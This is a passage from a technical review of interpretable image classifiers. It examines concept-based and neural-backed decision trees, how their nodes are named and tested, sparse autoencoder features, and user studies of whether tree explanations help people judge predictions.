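The gain is the increase in accuracy from using real concepts, as a percentage of the accuracy with random phrases. It is larger for the tree than for the flat bottleneck on every image set, and Wang and Paschke take this as evidence that the tree relies more on the meaning of the concepts. On ImageNet, the flat bottleneck is no more accurate with real concepts than with random phrases.

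The tree's advantage, though, comes from dividing the phrases among its nodes, which lowers its accuracy when the phrases are random. When every node received as many random phrases as the whole flat bottleneck, the two models were about equally accurate (88.94% and 89.68% with 64 phrases). When 60 random phrases were divided among the nodes, accuracy fell from 88.41% for a tree with one inner node to 54.05% for one with nine. A builder who gives each node plenty of concepts therefore loses the advantage. Even in the published setting, the tree reaches 69.61% on ImageNet with random phrases, compared with 72.88% with real concepts.

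The way concepts were selected may also explain part of the gain. In a separate test, Wang and Paschke filled the nodes with real concepts chosen at random, which gave 81.25% on CIFAR-10, against 92.26% for concepts chosen by the regression. The random phrases seem not to have been selected by regression. If so, about two thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing phrases that happen to separate the classes, and a third from using real concepts. On CUB, real concepts chosen at random reached 57.54%, so using real concepts appears to account for more than half of the gain there. A fairer control would put the random phrases through the same regression.

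### Clustered and random trees

Wang and Paschke also varied the tree itself. They compared their clustering of CLIP averages with a clustering of a linear classifier's weights, as in neural-backed decision trees, and with a clustering of random vectors:

| Tree built from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image vectors | 92.26% | 72.16% | 85.44% | 65.79% | 71.24% |
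| Classifier weights | 91.00% | 71.13% | 82.28% | 66.24% | 70.84% |
| Random vectors | 90.82% | 69.97% | 81.53% | 60.44% | 60.35% |

This is close to the random-tree control missing for neural-backed decision trees, and the random tree comes last every time. On TinyImageNet it loses 11 points, which is good evidence that sensible groups help there. But on CIFAR-10 the tree from classifier weights beats the random one by only 0.18 points, which is almost no evidence that its groups help. The paper doesn't report how many random trees each figure is based on, and on other data the result has varied a lot between random trees.

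### Whether the detectors match their names

In the trained trees, named concepts sometimes contributed to predictions for images that didn't contain them. A photograph of bowling activated "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. A photograph of the clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, activated "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", the second perhaps because of the word "clean" in the class name. The model classified both photographs correctly, with path probabilities of about 99%. For a Painted Bunting, which has a blue head and red breast, the last node relied on green wing feathers.

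Wang and Paschke suggest that CLIP matches a phrase to the whole image rather than to a particular object in it. Its similarity scores also have no natural cutoff between "present" and "absent". The cue ball markings scored 0.16, and the correct "ten-pin setup" scored only 0.30. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's measure of leakage requires reliable yes/no labels for comparison, so it can't be applied to a model that has only these scores.

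Some concept names describe properties that an image can't show. The first node of Alaniz and Akata's tree for AWA2 separates animals that eat meat from those that don't. A photograph of a resting fox doesn't show its diet, so the detector must respond to the looks of foxes, cats, dogs and bears, which the node's label doesn't describe. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mentions "spicy" and "loud" as similar cases in lists written by language models.

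They also object that concepts chosen in advance may be impossible to learn from the images or too weak to predict the class. Their own method starts from features that a network has already learned, and has a language model name them. They call a concept name "only a hypothesis", so they train new detectors for the named concepts instead of using the original features as detectors. The language model labels up to about 1,000 images per concept for this training.

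Human labels make it possible to check a detector, but accuracy, the usual measure, is a weak test. The CUB detectors in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's study predicted 94.82% of concept labels correctly. If a concept appears in only a tenth of the images, a detector that always predicts "absent" is right 90% of the time. The study's labels also come from a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A detector could therefore match the "black wing" label on every image by recognising the species, without using the wing.

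Only images in which the concept and the class don't match can show whether a detector has learned the concept or the class. In an example from Alaniz and Akata, two photographs of tigers followed the same path through the tree until the "stripes" node. There the output for a white tiger without visible stripes was "no", and the tree classified it as a lion. That output is an error according to the class labels, but a detector that had only learned to recognise tigers would probably have output "yes". The mistake is therefore better evidence that the node responds to stripes than any number of correctly classified orange tigers.

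## Naming the nodes and testing the names

In trees over class groups or filters, people name the nodes once training is finished. Each name is a guess about what the node responds to, usually based on the classes below the node, the images that activate it most or outlined regions of images. All three can lead to a convincing name for a node that responds to something else.

### Names from lists of classes

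Wan and colleagues use WordNet to name the inner nodes of a neural-backed decision tree. A program labels each node with the nearest ancestor shared by all the classes below it. In their example, dog and cat share the ancestors "mammal" and "living thing", so the program chooses "mammal", the nearer one.

Some labels are far too broad. The weaker of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Wan and colleagues compared put airplane, cat and frog in one branch. These have little in common in WordNet beyond being physical objects, and "object" fits all ten classes. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measure how well a shared ancestor fits with

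$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $C$ is the set of classes in the group, $h$ is their nearest shared ancestor and $L(h)$ is the set of all classes under $h$. For airplane, cat and frog, coverage is 3/10.

Olson and colleagues applied this score to sparse autoencoder features from DINOv2, a large vision transformer. In layer 24, one feature responded to seven bird species but had a coverage of only 0.119, because ImageNet has many more birds. In layer 36, 90 features that responded to several classes had full coverage, for groups such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments. These 90 are under 1% of the layer's 12,288 features, and some of the groups are tiny. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, for example. But coverage is easy to compute for any tree with WordNet labels, and a builder could use it to drop labels that fit badly.

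WordNet also has no suitable name for many groups of classes. It has no entry that unites pencils and wires as cylindrical things, or fish and boats as things found in water. Wan and colleagues found many such groups in their tree for CIFAR-100, including some whose images share a blue background. WordNet still provides labels for these nodes, but the labels don't describe what the classes have in common.

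A language model can draw names from a wider vocabulary. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, train image classifiers whose final features are each 0 or 1. Their model has no tree, but each feature divides the classes into two groups, as a tree node does. They give a language model the class names on each side and ask which attribute distinguishes the two lists. For one feature of a classifier trained on CUB, the labels were "Terrestrial Woodland Foragers" for one side and aquatic, marine and aerial birds for the other. The labels for four other features concerned bill shape, habitat, foraging method and yellow plumage.

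These labels are more specific than "object", but the language model never receives an image. Park and colleagues compared the first label with 20 photographs and found that it fitted well. But photographs of woodland birds usually show leaves, and those of seabirds usually show water or sky. A feature that responded only to the background could produce the same two lists and much the same photographs. The label for foraging method, which separates extracting food from snatching it, describes behaviour that a photograph of a perched bird doesn't show.

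Park and colleagues also use the labels to explain a mistake. Most photographs of Bewick's Wren give the values 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 for the five most important features, but one misclassified photograph gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. According to the labels, the model misclassified it because the bird seemed to have a stout bill and yellow plumage and to be in open grassland. The model did produce the four changed values, but the explanation in words is only as reliable as the labels.

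WordNet and the language model both label a node using only the list of classes below it. Neither uses the node's weights, which determine what it responds to, so two nodes with the same classes below them get the same label even if one responds to fur and the other to carpets. Both methods would also label a tree whose classes had been randomly shuffled. A builder who uses a language model can check whether its labels for shuffled lists sound any less convincing than its labels for the real ones.

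### Names from images and outlined regions

Townsend and colleagues instead labelled ERIC's filters from the ten images that activated each one most. In the network for desert roads, forest roads and streets, three filters had top images only from the street class, and they labelled these "wall", "car" and "crowd". Other filters were harder to label. Filter 88 was labelled "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. The images for filter 269 shared little except something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or some planks. Townsend and colleagues called it "TreesMisc" and suggested that the filter may respond to a regularity that people don't immediately see.

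ERIC's rule for desert roads, "grass but no trees", reads very clearly, but the doubtful "TreesMisc" is one of its three tree filters.

The ten images that activate a filter most strongly are also a poor sample for naming an on/off test. The filter's response may exceed its average, and so count as "on", for a third or even half of the training images, and the top ten show little about the rest. Someone naming the test should also look at images just above and just below the threshold.

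For nodes that represent groups of classes, Wan and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and searched ImageNet for the images whose feature vectors were most similar to the node's vector. After training with the tree supervision loss, the images closest to "animal" included sea creatures, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Without that loss, the closest images mostly resembled the training classes, such as dogs. This suggests that the retrained node responds to more than the classes below it, though the evidence is only a few pictures.

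Network Dissection, a method from 2017, replaces the human inspector with images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. *Net2Vec* (2018) describes a slightly modified version, which marks the positions where a filter's activation exceeds a threshold, enlarges this map to the size of the image and compares it with the outlines. The overlap with a concept is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

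where $M$ is the area that the filter marks, $L$ is the area that people outlined, and the sums run over all images. If a filter marks 20 squares, wings cover 30 and the two share 10, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. The filter gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap. *Net2Vec* tested 682 concepts. The method needs no training and no gradients, as *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) points out, so it works on any convolutional network.

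Padalkar and colleagues' NeSyFOLD labels its filters in a similar way, using outlines from ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, as Sawant and Krejčí describe. A filter in its road rules can therefore get a label like "house3_building1".

One concept on a list will always match a filter best, even if none matches it well, so a builder should report the overlap along with the name. Overlap shows only where a filter responds. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a heat map over a red sports car, which doesn't reveal whether the model relies on the car, the colour or the sporty look. A filter whose marked area coincides with cars is ambiguous in the same way.

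A fixed list causes a similar problem in Mu, Dou and colleagues' *ConceptFlow* (2025). They blend a picture of the pattern each filter has learned into the input image, then measure how much attention the network gives to each concept on the list. The attention scores always add up to 1, so a filter that matches none of the concepts is still assigned some. But when they brightened the corner of a handwritten digit to check the scores, those for "cornered shape" and "digit 7" rose.

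### Why one filter can have several meanings

Townsend and colleagues assume that each filter responds to one thing and can therefore have a single label, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. A network has more patterns to represent than it has filters, so it can store patterns as combinations of filters, which is called *superposition*.

A toy network with four filters shows how this works. Suppose every pattern activates two filters. Four filters form six different pairs, so they can represent six patterns:

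| Pattern | Filters that respond |
|---|---|
| Wing | 1 and 2 |
| Wheel | 1 and 3 |
| Grass | 1 and 4 |
| Window | 2 and 3 |
| Fur | 2 and 4 |
| Water | 3 and 4 |

Filter 1 responds to wings, wheels and grass, which have nothing in common. Later layers can still distinguish these patterns because they use both filters of each pair. They confuse patterns only when the patterns occur together. For example, a wing next to water activates all four filters, as does a wheel next to fur. The arrangement therefore suits patterns that rarely occur in the same place.

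A tree that tests only filter 1 cannot distinguish wings from wheels. If wings activate the filter most strongly, its top ten images will all show wings, and the label "wing" will look perfect.

Real networks spread concepts over several filters. *Net2Vec* found that weighted combinations of filters matched outlined concepts better than single filters did. According to *How convolutional neural network see the world*, about 8 filters were nearly enough for parts and materials, and about 16 for objects. Each path in ERIC's best trees tests at most six filters.

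Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. An encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of features, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. In the toy network, an autoencoder with six features could represent each pattern with its own feature, and a tree could then test features instead of filters.

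It doesn't always work out so neatly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three known failures, and each would cause problems in a tree:

- **Splitting.** Several features share one concept. A tree that tests just one of them sends some images with the concept down the "no" branch.
- **Absorption.** A general feature stays off in cases that a more specialised feature covers. A "bird" feature might be off for penguins, and the tree would then treat a penguin as "not a bird".
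- **Composition.** Concepts that often occur together merge into one feature, such as a bird and the branch it sits on.

Trees are especially sensitive to the first two, because they treat the absence of a response as evidence.

### Whether the labels matter

Townsend and colleagues argue that the labels matter less than whether the filters respond to clearly different sets of images. Before labelling, their rule for streets is "LW is on and SG is off", where LW and SG are arbitrary codes for the crowd and grass filters. Naming the filters doesn't change the rule's predictions. Some filters may also respond to useful patterns that people have no word for yet, and a method that accepted only familiar concepts would miss them.

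Marconato and colleagues argue that people can understand a representation only if its concepts match their own, and that the same label can mean different things to different people. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which would be meaningless to a patient.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different uses of a tree. The coded rule is enough for someone who wants a small program that imitates the network, but nobody can apply "LW and not SG" to a photograph without running the network. With the labels, a reader can predict that a photograph of an empty street won't satisfy the rule. If it does, the label is misleading. Critics are therefore right that untested labels explain nothing to a person, however faithful the rules are. The obvious way to test a label is to check the predictions that people would make from it.

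### Testing a label on unseen classes

Wan and colleagues check a node's label with images of classes that the network did not train on:

1. Choose a label to test, such as "animal" against "vehicle".
2. Collect images of new classes that clearly belong on one side, such as elephants.
3. Pass the images through the node and record which branch each one takes.
4. Compute the share that takes the expected branch. If it is low, try a different label.

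If someone tries many labels on the same images, one may fit by luck, so the final choice needs a fresh set of images.

For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, 80% to 95% of unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100 took the expected branch at the root. Wan and colleagues then tested the tree of a ResNet18 on new classes from TinyImageNet and compared it with an ordinary ResNet18. They counted the ordinary network's answer as correct if its predicted class belonged to the right group.

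| Groups that the node separates | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree node | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% | 8.7 |
| Placental, vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% | 9.4 |
| Carnivore, ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% | 16.4 |
| Motor vehicle, craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% | 8.5 |

The node is better in every row, but the comparison is uneven in all but the first. A node has two possible answers, so random guessing gets 50%. The ordinary network has ten, and for "carnivore" against "ungulate", only cat and dog count as carnivores and only deer and horse as ungulates, so random guessing gets 20%. The ordinary network can also be marked wrong for mistaking a bear for a frog, a mistake the node cannot make. This probably explains part of the 16-point lead that Wan and colleagues emphasise. A fairer test would give the ordinary network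 the same choice by comparing its total probability for cat and dog with its total for deer and horse.

"Animal" and "vehicle" together cover all ten classes, so neither model can answer outside them. The 8.7-point lead in that row is the best evidence in the table. Even this lead may come from the training rather than the node, because only the tree's network was trained with the tree supervision loss. Running the retrained network without its tree would separate the two effects.

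The accuracies are modest. At 54.89%, the "placental" node does little better than chance. Its label is also faulty, since placental mammals are vertebrates. The other branch probably holds bird and frog, whose nearest shared ancestor in WordNet is "vertebrate". For the first row, the paper gives the number of unseen classes but not how many are animals. If 50 of the 71 were, a node that always chose "animal" would be right about 70% of the time.

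The test also places every image directly at the node. In the full tree, an unseen image of a carnivore first passes through the root, which sends about a quarter of unseen images down the wrong branch.

High accuracy would still not show what a node responds to. Elephants and camels usually stand on grass or sand, and buses and tractors on roads or fields, so a node that responded to the ground could place most of them correctly.

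### Comparing rival labels

Images are more informative when two labels lead to different predictions about them. Wan and colleagues provide two such cases. They took photographs of seashores and teddy bears from TinyImageNet and followed them through a tree, again trained on CIFAR-10.

The seashore photographs contain no vehicles, yet 88% of them ended up in a group that Wan and colleagues describe as "vehicle with blue context", mostly at "ship". The label "vehicle" would not predict this result, but "blue background" or "water" would. Those labels might still fail on other images. A white airplane in a brown hangar is a vehicle without any blue, so the branch it takes would show whether the vehicle matters as well.

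The result for teddy bears is less clear. The tree sent 90% of them to "animal" and 30% to "dog", more than to any other class. Wan and colleagues see this as generalisation to stuffed animals and attribute the preference for "dog" to similar colour and texture. Strictly, a toy is not an animal, so "furry" predicts the result better than "animal" does. But a teddy bear also has the shape of an animal, with a head, ears and four limbs. Testing the tree on fur coats, which have only the texture, and plastic horses, which have only the shape, would show which label fits.

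These percentages also need a baseline, because even an image that fits neither branch must take one. If 80% of desert photographs also went to the vehicle side, the 88% for seashores would be weak evidence that the node responds to blue or water. Anyone who repeats this test should include object-free scenes that lack the suspected cue, and should write down each label's predictions before looking at the results.

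### Changing the image or the network

Seashores differ from ships in many ways at once. An intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so it gives stronger evidence. For a node labelled "black wing" that depends on a single filter, three interventions are useful:

- **Recolour the wing** in the photograph. If the label is right, the image should take the other branch.
- **Keep the wing and replace the background.** The branch should stay the same.
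- **Set the filter to zero** inside the network. If the network relies on the filter, the class scores should change.

The first two tests check the label and the third checks whether the network uses the filter, so a filter can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Marconato and colleagues use a formal version of the second intervention. They hold one factor of the image fixed, vary all the others and measure how much the model's score for the concept changes. For each value of the fixed factor, they take the largest change instead of the average. This suits a tree with hard routing, because a single misleading background can send an image down the wrong branch.

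Photographs that differ in only one respect are hard to find, so Klotz and colleagues made synthetic ones. Each image pair in their sets, synCUB and synCOCO, differs in exactly one attribute or object, such as a bird's belly that is plain in one image and striped in the other. The researchers first match each attribute with the sparse autoencoder features that best predict its human annotations. Since each feature may capture only part of an attribute, the method adds features one at a time to cover cases that earlier ones missed, and treats the attribute as present if any of them is active.

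This works when different features respond to striped bellies on different kinds of bird. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a striped belly requires both.

The score for an added attribute is then

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

where $I$ is the set of matched features, and $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are 1 if feature $i$ is active before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise. If adding stripes switches the matched features on in 60 of 100 pairs, switches them off in 5 and changes nothing in the others, the average is 0.55. A similar score for removed attributes should be negative. Klotz and colleagues found that features with better matches to the annotations also tended to respond better to the edits. But larger autoencoders improved the matches and often made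 the responses to edits worse, so they recommend moderate sizes.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, changed both the image and the network. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's last feature maps and chose eight that seemed easy to interpret, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, the tests used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

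| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch where the feature is strongest | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3-by-3 area around the strongest patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3-by-3 area | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

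The features identify areas that matter to the predictions. Blurring the larger, 3-by-3 area changed almost five times as many predictions as blurring a random one. The share of predictions that changed ranged from 54% for one feature to 4% for another. But a 3-by-3 area covers almost a fifth of the image, so it contains much more than a single part such as a landing gear.

Setting the feature itself to zero changed no predictions. Sharma concludes that the network spreads its evidence over many features and places, so that no single feature decides the answer. If a tree had a node for "landing gear" based on this feature, switching the feature off could send an image down another branch while the network's answer stayed the same. The node would fairly summarize where the evidence lies but not how the network reaches its decision. Sharma points out that removing whole groups of related features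 might have a larger effect. The eight hand-picked features also may not represent the other 8,184.

Some features have several meanings. The feature labeled "landing gear" sometimes responds to engines, and the 50 image patches that activate it most strongly all come from Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" could also be the right label. Testing the feature on photographs of other aircraft with similar landing gear could show which label fits better.

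### Retraining the network

A label may pass all these tests and still describe something that arose by chance in one training run. Wan and colleagues conclude from the tree with airplane, cat and frog in one branch that a weak network's tree offers no insight into a strong network's decisions. But the two networks they compared also differ in size, and the odd branch may come from how they extracted the tree.

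A proper stability test would change only the random starting weights. A builder could train the same network ten times, make a tree from each and count how many trees contain each group of classes. If cat and dog form a group in all ten trees, but airplane, cat and frog form a group in only one, the second group is probably an accident. To compare filters, the builder also has to match them across networks by how they respond to the same images, because filter 7 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another.

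Accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Wan and colleagues also rebuilt the tree every ten epochs during training. Their best version reached 94.88% on CIFAR-10 and 76.04% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.82% and 77.09% for trees built from fully trained weights. Even if the groups changed considerably between rebuilds, these accuracies would hardly reflect it.

Sparse autoencoders add a second source of instability, because retraining the autoencoder can change its features even when the network stays the same. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests whether separately trained autoencoders break down the same input in the same way, and whether their individual features respond to the same things. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cite five studies that describe such features as unstable or fragile. If a feature disappears after retraining,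 a tree built on it would lose a node even though the network had not changed.

A stable label can still be wrong. If nearly every gull in the training set flies over water, ten networks may all learn to rely on the water, and the same wrong label will seem to fit all ten.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Even an untrained autoencoder with thousands of features is likely to contain a few that match any given concept by chance, and a larger one will contain more. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the matching score of an untrained autoencoder, which has random weights, from that of the trained one. Using features from CLIP and DINOv2, they found that only two of the measures they compared, their matching score and their score for edited images, reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

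*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison by eye. It takes rarely active features from four layers of CLIP and shows images that activate each one at different strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random baseline was "not always sharp". A related test on a language model measured how well a single feature could predict a concept. An autoencoder whose decoder stayed frozen during training scored 0.669, and a fully trained one scored 0.721. A good match with a concept is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with such a baseline.

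Other common measures don't show whether a feature responds to only one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the 16 images that activate each feature most. Of about 75 million pairs, only some 16,000 had any of these images in common, and the shared images made up more than half of the combined set in only 20 pairs. The features are clearly distinct, but a feature can have its own set of top images and still respond to several unrelated things.

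Chiaburu and colleagues test whether a label can be used to predict a feature's activations. They divide images into a 4-by-4 grid and have one model describe each square in words. A language model receives the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposes a label. It then uses the label to predict the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the label is useless for predicting them.

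They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image sets, which makes nine combinations for each kind:

| Kind of autoencoder | Variance explained | Average label score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps only the strongest features | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one by one | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

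All of them rebuild the network's activations well, but even the best labels predict the features' responses only moderately. In one setup, randomly shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the labels carry information. Part of the shortfall may come from visual detail lost in the descriptions rather than from the features.

In a survey of 16 people using 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The label scores did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, such as sparsity or how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Anyone building a tree from sparse autoencoder features therefore needs to test each label, because a feature that does well on those measures may still have an inaccurate label.

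## Testing whether people can follow and use the trees

A tree may not help its reader even if its labels have passed every test. In studies so far, people tend to like and believe tree explanations, but the trees have barely helped them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### What a study has to measure

An explanation is most useful for spotting errors. Someone who sees the path "animal, mammal" next to a photograph of an airplane should notice that the prediction is wrong. A study can also ask people to predict the model's output on a new image, which shows whether they have learned how the model works, including the mistakes it tends to make. If people use the model's predictions to make the final decision, the study should measure whether they accept the correct ones and overrule the wrong ones.

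The overall rate of agreement doesn't show this. If people follow a model 80% of the time and it is right 70% of the time, they copy its mistakes in at least 10% of their answers.

Asking people which explanation they trust or prefer doesn't test whether they can follow or use it. They may trust an explanation because it is informative or because it sounds convincing, and we can't tell which from their answers.

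### Three surveys on neural-backed trees

Wan and colleagues compared neural-backed decision trees with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. All three of their surveys used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

One survey tested whether people can spot a model's errors. Participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. For the tree, the explanation was the path with its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", without the final class. For the ordinary network, it was a saliency map with class probabilities. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Wan and colleagues conclude that people recognise mistakes nearly three times better with the tree.

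With the tree, people got 237 of 600 responses right. If every response picks one of three images, they would be expected to get 200 right by guessing, only 37 fewer. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the mistake, they recognised it about 9% of the time.

The saliency result of 87 is too far below 200 for chance to explain. The maps may have looked most convincing on the wrong predictions. Or people may have been able to skip a question or answer "unsure", which would make 200 the wrong baseline for both results. The paper doesn't say how the survey recorded answers.

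Wan and colleagues point out that about 37% of the tree's errors occur at the last decision, which the survey hid. But if people had caught all the errors at earlier decisions and guessed on the rest, they would still have found about 450 of the 600 mistakes. People could also beat chance by choosing the path with the lowest percentages, without reading the names. A version of the survey with percentages but no names would show how much the names contribute.

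In another survey, people classified images so blurred that they got only 27.2% right unaided. In a second version, people also saw the ordinary network's prediction with a saliency map and the tree's prediction with its path. The two predictions always differed. Each was right in 30% of the examples, and both were wrong in the other 40%. With this help, accuracy rose to 42.5%. Of the 600 responses, 312 (52%) followed the tree, 167 (28%) followed the ordinary network and 119 followed neither.

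People followed the tree nearly twice as often as they followed an equally accurate network. If every example got the same number of responses, the tree was right for about 180 of the 600 responses, so at least 132 of the 312 responses that followed it were wrong. Readers need to know how often people followed the tree when it was right and when it was wrong, but the paper doesn't report these figures.

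The last survey showed people a saliency map and a tree path as the explanations of two "experts" and asked which expert they trusted, if either. The tree and the network gave the same prediction for every image in this survey. Of the 374 people who chose an expert, 65.9% chose the tree, and on misclassified images the share was 73.5%. Both experts were wrong on those images, so the best answer was "neither", but the paper doesn't report how many people gave it.

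Wan and colleagues read both results as showing that people trust the trees more than saliency maps. That is true, but the trees seem to persuade people more than they help them understand the predictions. If people had used the path to check the prediction, fewer of them should have preferred the tree when it was wrong, but its lead grew. One possible reason is that a path can be mostly right even when it ends at the wrong class. An image of a cat that the tree mistakes for a dog still passes through "animal" and "mammal", and a reader who agrees with those two steps may accept the next one too.

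### Judging the nodes of a ProtoTree

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two heat-map methods, GradCAM and BagNet, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. The comparison of all four methods used bird photographs from CUB and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

In the *agreement task*, participants see one prediction with its explanation and judge whether the prediction is right:

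| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

People believed most predictions, right or wrong, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The difference between right and wrong predictions was smallest for ProtoTree. In another version, people looked for the first step on the path they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than guessing. The same participants got 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so the difficulty seems to have been judging whether the nodes were right, rather than following the tree.

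In the *distinction task*, participants choose the correct prediction out of four, so guessing gets 25%. On images that the models had classified correctly, people scored 71.2% with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. ProtoTree's score isn't fully comparable because its participants saw the tree's decisions up to the last two nodes, then judged whether each remaining prototype was present in the photograph, which led them to one of four classes. If both nodes were equally hard, people agreed with the tree about 58% of the time at each node, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

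Kim and colleagues showed only the last two decisions because the full tree, with 511 nodes and up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Pruning cuts the tree to about 200 nodes but hardly shortens the explanation of a single prediction, which still takes about eight tests. A person who matches the tree's decision 58% of the time at each node would match all eight decisions only about 1% of the time.

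Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, so people could hardly tell from the two patches which branch the tree would take.

Participants still valued the explanations, even though the explanations mostly failed to help them find mistakes. Across all the studies, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

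### Objections to this design

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise several of these choices in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. HIVE tests only two prototype models, on one image set. Participants give fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the options differently. HIVE marks prototypes with rectangles, which can cover much more than the area the model responded to. It also groups prototypes by class and hides their scores, so participants don't see what many of these models use to decide.

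The objection to ratings weakens the similarity result but not the distinction result, because answers in the distinction task are either right or wrong. The rectangles are a serious problem for ProtoTree, whose display did little better than chance in other tests. The point about grouping applies mainly to models like ProtoPNet. Davoodi and colleagues accept the agreement and distinction tasks as adequate for ProtoTree.

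Their own study compared seven methods on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the most active area and asked people simple questions about pairs of pictures, with "both" and "none" among the options:

| Method | Prototypes that people found interpretable | Matches that people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
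| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| TesNet, the best of the seven | 95.2% | 43.0% |

ProtoTree's 89.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions defined a good patch as one that contains relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. A patch confined to a bird's wing passes even if no one can tell whether its colour or its shape matters. The 35.0% is more relevant to reading the tree, because each node compares a prototype with a patch of a new photograph. That figure is low even with the better outlines, so the rectangles can't fully explain the mismatch in HIVE.

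Davoodi and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's answer from its ten strongest prototypes. They left out ProtoTree because the test didn't suit a tree. For ProtoPNet, participants were right 96.0% of the time. But each prototype came with its class number and a confidence score, so participants could find the answer by comparing these numbers without looking at the pictures.

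### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a user study of tree explanations for image classifiers in these two years. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tested decision trees, but they explained a driving assistant's advice. Some of these trees deliberately included irrelevant features, such as rush-hour traffic. Several studies have tested prototypes and named concepts without a tree.

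*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its predictions. The researchers ran a version of the agreement task with 60 people per image set. On CUB, people who saw the explanations believed 70.6% of the wrong predictions but only 61.1% of the right ones.

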